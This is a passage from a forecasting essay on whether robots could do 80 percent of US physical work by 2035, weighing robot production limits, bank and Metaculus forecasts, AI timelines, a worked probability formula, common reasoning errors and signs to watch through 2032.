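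The deadline makes this harder, because the use reading covers the whole of 2035, so most of the fleet would have to be at work by January 2035. If factories reached ten million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and stayed at that rate, they would make 40 million for the entire world from 2031 through 2034. Output could keep growing after 2030, but American employers would be competing with employers in other countries for the robots.

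That schedule also requires robots that can do most manual work by the end of 2027, about a year from now. The 2026 trials give little reason to expect that. If such robots arrived at the end of 2030, the same three-year expansion would end in late 2033, leaving about a year to fill the country's workplaces. Production limits alone make reaching 80 percent very unlikely on the use reading, unless AI greatly speeds up factory building as well as robot design.

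### What the banks forecast

Investment banks publish the best-known forecasts of robot sales. They are interested parties because they earn money when clients trade shares and when robot companies raise capital. 龙 reports in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用* that Goldman Sachs gave its clients a list of companies that stand to benefit, and Shah reports that JPMorgan named the parts suppliers it favours.

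Goldman's forecasts have also been unstable. 龙 gives the old and new numbers of humanoids in its latest revision:

| Year | Previous forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 51,000 | 75,000 |
| 2030 | 256,000 | 890,000 |
| 2035 | 1.4 million | 6.5 million |

Goldman now expects the market to be worth about $138 billion in 2035. It had already raised its forecast for that year from $6 billion to $38 billion, according to Dünya's *Goldman Sachs pazar hedefini 6 kat büyüttü*, so the estimate has grown 23-fold in two steps. Real progress may justify part of the increase, but a forecast that changes this much is weak evidence of the market's size in 2035.

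JPMorgan expects US factories to make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids a year by 2030 and about 1.5 million by 2035. Shah reports that most American makers other than Tesla are aiming for only 10,000 to 30,000 a year. JPMorgan's 2030 figure therefore depends heavily on Tesla or on many new plants. Agility plans to make about 7,000 units of its Digit robot by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035, according to Crowe. IDTechEx, which sells market research, expects worldwide shipments of about 1.8 million in 2036, less than a third of what Goldman forecasts for 2035.

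None of these forecasts comes close to the fleet in the middle case. If the sales Goldman forecasts grew steadily between 2030 and 2035, companies would buy about 17 million humanoids from 2031 through 2035. Even if all of them went to the United States and each replaced 2,000 hours of human work a year, they would do about 27 percent of American physical work. The same calculation for JPMorgan's forecast of US output gives about 7 percent. The 17 million humanoids from Goldman's forecast could do 80 percent of the work only if they all worked in the United States, at full human speed, for about 17 hours a day, every day of the year.

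## Turning the evidence into a probability

There is no published forecast of whether robots will be able to do 80 percent of physical work by 2035. The closest ones are about employment, robot production, single achievements such as building a house, or AI in general. A forecaster can use them as evidence after working out which of the four readings each one fits.

### Forecasts about jobs

Employment forecasts are closest to the use reading. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines individual predictions of how employment in US occupations will change between 2025 and 2035. The table shows the combined forecasts on 5 December 2026, each based on predictions from 48 to 56 people.

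| Occupation | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers and movers | −22.6% | −6.5% | +6.5% |
| Janitors and cleaners | −16.8% | −2.8% | +6.8% |
| Restaurant servers | −14.4% | −1.8% | +11.6% |
| Construction workers | −16.3% | −0.7% | +11.6% |
| Registered nurses | +1.4% | +11.8% | +28.7% |

If robots did 80 percent of labourers' and movers' work and the amount of work stayed the same, employment in the occupation would fall by 80 percent. For it to fall by only 6.5 percent, the amount of lifting and carrying would have to grow to 4.7 times today's level. The forecasters evidently think robots are very unlikely to do 80 percent of the work, even in an occupation that suits them fairly well.

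These numbers are much weaker evidence about capability, because an employer may keep workers whom a robot could replace. One professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* thinks it is nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. That forecast could be right even if, as another forecaster points out, eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots.

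Nautilus describes a vote among roboticists that also concerns use. About 3,000 people at a conference in China heard a debate on whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. Around 80 percent voted no beforehand and 90 percent afterwards. This is evidence against robots actually doing 80 percent of physical work by 2035, although the question included office workers and left out robots of other shapes. The shift during the debate adds little evidence, because Goldberg attributes it mainly to the argument that US unemployment has stayed roughly constant through a century of inventions. That argument concerns whether people find new jobs, not what robots can do.

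Robot makers can be far more optimistic. David Reger, chief executive of Germany's Neura Robotics, expects robots to take every physical task within two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. Taken literally, that means 100 percent on the use reading by about 2031. But the same article describes a government-backed Japanese plan to deploy more than ten million humanoids by 2040, while doing 80 percent of physical work in the United States alone would take about 52 million robots in the middle case. Reger's claim therefore deserves very little weight.

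### Forecasts of particular achievements

In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) give a 60 percent chance that factories will have made more than a billion general-purpose robots by the end of 2035. To count, a robot must handle unfamiliar objects and adapt to unfamiliar places without human control. It doesn't have to match a person's speed, reliability or cost, so the forecast is about whether there would be enough robots for the use reading of the question, not whether they would work at human level.

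It also assumes very fast growth. Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumps. Output would then have to roughly double every year until 2035 to reach a billion robots in total, and about half of them would be built in the final year, too late to do much of that year's work. Metaculus forecasters were more cautious. In October 2025, they expected companies to sell about 3.5 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031 (*How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally*, 2024).

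Ren and Khoja's other robot forecast comes closer to measuring capability. They give a 75 percent chance that, by the end of 2033, a crew of robots will build a house of at least 1,200 square feet, doing all the on-site work from preparing the ground to roofing and installing the utilities. Success would be strong evidence on the purpose-built reading, since building work includes much that robots now do badly. But a single house would satisfy the forecast, even if it took two years to build and cost ten times the normal amount.

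Forecasts of household robots are closest to the ordinary-workplace reading, although they cover only a small part of paid work. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave 2030 as a median date for robots that run households entirely by themselves, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was August 2032. The median for a robot on sale that can safely change a baby's nappy was July 2041, according to Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). Only 18 people answered the nappy question, but the nine-year gap suggests that forecasters expect personal care to come long after chores.

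Forecasters have also become more optimistic about what robots will be able to learn. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 45 percent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, they gave it a 74 percent chance. The question sets no standard for how well the robot must do those tasks, so the increase is stronger evidence of faster learning than of human-level work.

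### Forecasts about AI

Cotra forecasts that AI will probably be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. That would require a different set of tasks from 80 percent of physical work. AI would have to manage without any human help, but it wouldn't need to replace waiters or hairdressers. Her forecast also includes a route that needs few ordinary robots, in which very advanced AI invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Only part of her probability therefore applies to this question.

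In the same conversation with Cotra, Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or more that are affordable and easy to repair. This delay is a reason to assign low probabilities to the cost and use readings. It does not rule out an early prototype, which would be enough for the purpose-built reading.

Two forecasts from November 2026 concern how soon AI might speed up robotics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full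 automation. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and a colleague had put artificial general intelligence (AGI) three decades away. AGI and full automation may not be the same milestone, but Erdil's forecast seems to have moved many years earlier.

A panel of AI experts was more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives a chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039.

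The panel may have been too cautious. Its median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

### A worked estimate for ordinary workplaces

To get from 24 percent of physical work to 80 percent on the ordinary-workplace reading, robots would have to learn about 14 percent of the remaining work each year, seven times the past rate. AI is the most likely cause of such a large change of pace, so it makes sense to estimate the chances separately with and without its help:

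P = p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀

- P is the probability that robots can do 80 percent of physical work by the deadline.
- p is the probability that, before 2030, AI can do nearly all the computer-based work in robotics research and companies use it for that on a large scale.
- q₁ is the probability that robots reach 80 percent if this happens.
- q₀ is the probability that they reach 80 percent if it does not.

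The definition of p describes something people could check in 2030. If p were instead the chance that AI speeds up robotics "enough", q₁ would be 100 percent by definition and the formula would be no help.

Suppose that p is 0.4, q₁ is 0.5 and q₀ is 0.05. Then:

P = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23

The result is 23 percent. The inputs are examples rather than measurements. The next table changes one input at a time and holds the other two fixed.

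| Input changed | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.2 | 14% | 0.7 | about 37% |
| q₁ | 0.2 | 11% | 0.8 | 35% |
| q₀ | 0.01 | 21% | 0.15 | 29% |

The estimated probability is about 5 percent when all three inputs are at their low values and about 60 percent when all three are at their high values. Given that range, a forecaster who reports 23 percent should not insist that it is more accurate than 18 or 28 percent.

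A q₁ of 0.5 assumes a good deal of success, though it may look low for a future with such capable AI. Robots would need to cope with unfamiliar places, have hands that can do some of the work robot hands can't do now, and become reliable at hundreds of tasks. If each of these had an 80 percent chance, given success at the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 51 percent.

### Evidence that should change the inputs

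The forecasts about AI mainly affect p. Somebody who shares Patel's view might set p at 0.6, which raises the result to 32 percent. Somebody who trusts the expert panel might set p at 0.1, which lowers the result to about 10 percent. However, the panel's definition of AGI is stricter than p requires, because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI could be excellent at robotics research but still be a poor lawyer.

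Evidence from inside robotics companies would be better than any of these forecasts. p should rise if AI agents began to choose experiments, launch training runs and find faults without human help. It should fall if companies still needed as many engineers for each new robot skill as they do now, or if governments stopped the development of more capable AI.

The main uncertainty in q₁ is how much of the difficulty is in software. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) writes that researchers long considered language models too slow and too weak at spatial reasoning to control a robot fully. He argues that new models are beginning to overcome these limits. If these models can control many kinds of robot directly, each improvement in AI will help robots almost immediately. q₁ should also rise if skilled people operating the best robot hands remotely can do most repair and care work, and fall if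 they cannot.

The best evidence about q₀ is how robots progress in the next few years, before AI can do most of the research. A higher q₀ would be justified if a robot foundation model did several jobs harder than warehouse picking, for paying customers and in buildings it had not trained in, but not if a company just released another video of a robot doing laundry.

An error in the estimate of what robots can do now would also change the forecast. If careful trials showed that they can do only 15 percent of physical work in ordinary workplaces, not 24 percent, both q₁ and q₀ should fall.

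### The other three readings

Under the purpose-built reading, p changes as well as the q's, because AI would only have to double the past pace by mid-2031. A forecaster might set p at 0.6, q₁ at 0.8 and q₀ at 0.4, which gives 64 percent. The value of q₀ is below one half because the past rate falls slightly short and Claude may have overestimated what robots can do today.

The cost reading requires robots to pass the ordinary-workplace test and also be cheap enough, so its probability cannot exceed the 23 percent for the ordinary-workplace reading. If robots that pass the test have a one-in-four chance of also being cheap enough by the deadline, the probability is about 6 percent. One in four may be too high, because many tasks would pass the test only shortly before the deadline, leaving little time for costs to fall.

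The use reading requires most of the robots to be at work by January 2035. If that happened in one in ten of the futures where robots are capable and cheap enough, the probability would be about 0.6 percent. Governments could subsidise robots that cost more than workers, so the true figure might be a little higher. Forecasts of the wider economy also suggest a low probability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) surveyed groups ranging from academic economists to the general public. The median respondent in every group expected only small declines in the share of people in the labour force by 2030.

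| Reading | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Purpose-built | 64% |
| Ordinary-workplace | 23% |
| Cost | 6% |
| Use | about 1% |

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to mix readings of the question, usually by starting from one reading and drawing a conclusion about another. For example, someone might note that robots can already do 74 percent of physical work and conclude that most manual jobs will soon disappear. Writing the reading beside every number prevents this.

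Forecasters can also count the same demonstration twice. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* lists Rivière and Denain's review among the factors behind its forecast. A forecaster who lowers an estimate because of the review, and then again because the Metaculus forecast is cautious, counts some of the same trials twice. Double counting can also push an estimate up, since a successful video might raise both today's score and the expected rate of progress. Forecasters can avoid this by tracing each claim to the original trial and deciding once how much that trial should count.

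Market forecasts mislead because they look precise. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects yearly humanoid shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million by 2030. But purchases can grow much faster than useful work. In 2025, production of humanoids rose tenfold while their real-world use rose by only 10 percent, according to Interact Analysis (2026). Anyone who argues about capability from units or dollars, without mentioning tasks, is probably treating purchases as evidence of useful work.

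A share of people is not a probability either. Ninety percent of the roboticists voted no, but that doesn't mean they gave humanoids a 10 percent chance. Everyone who voted no could have thought the chance was 40 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem in an earlier survey. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would describe AI progress in 2030 as "rapid", then reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after the blogger titotal showed how much the two numbers could differ. Suppose somebody thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90 percent of the time if progress is rapid and 20 percent of the time if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 percent.

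The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI covers only non-physical work, so it is not a forecast for robots. It also doesn't imply that robots must come later, since driverless taxis arrived before AI could do every office job.

### Signs to watch from 2027 to 2032

Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands and how many humanoids factories make. Lee would add what robots cost and how easily owners can repair them. Lee also thinks that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. Redesigning machines would help on the purpose-built reading but not in workplaces left as they are.

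According to UnHerd, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that two-legged robots would begin to do useful work with tradespeople by April 2028. A robot that carries plasterboard for a builder might fulfill that prediction, so it matters how many hours such robots work and how often somebody has to help them.

| Date | Sign | What to change if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Robots match a kindergartner at building with LEGO, as Metaculus forecasters expected in October 2025 | Raise q₀ slightly |
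| End of 2027 | AI can work alone for weeks like a remote employee, to which Ren and Khoja give 65% | Raise p |
| April 2028 | Robots work regularly with tradespeople on several building sites and need little help | Raise q₀ |
| End of 2029 | AI does nearly all the computer-based work in robotics research | Set p to 1; if it has not happened, set p to 0 |
| End of 2030 | AI can do over 99% of the computer-aided design work that people did in 2025, to which Ren and Khoja give 85% | Raise q₁, if new robot hands also reach the market faster |
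| End of 2031 | Robots repair several makes of machine and help to lift patients, with no more injuries than workers cause | Raise q₁ or q₀, whichever still applies |
| August 2032 | A reliable general household robot exists | Raise q₁ or q₀ slightly, because many paid jobs are harder |

The most important sign is whether AI is doing the research by the end of 2029. With the example inputs, the probability for ordinary workplaces should then rise from 23 percent to about 50 percent if it is, or fall to about 5 percent if it is not.

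Repeated scores would be even more useful than single events. Testers could apply the model criteria to the same 400 tasks every two years and compare the results with three possible paths that all start at 24 percent at the end of 2026.

| End of year | Steady progress to 80% by 2035 | Past rate until the end of 2029, then fast enough to reach 80% | Past rate throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 44% | 27% | 27% |
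| 2030 | 58% | 42% | 30% |
| 2032 | 69% | 62% | 33% |

A score of 27 percent at the end of 2028 should lower q₀ but would give little evidence about p or q₁, because a late acceleration would produce the same score at that point. By the end of 2032, the scores on the different paths differ widely. If robots were still at 33 percent then, they would have to learn a third of the remaining work every year to reach 80 percent in time.
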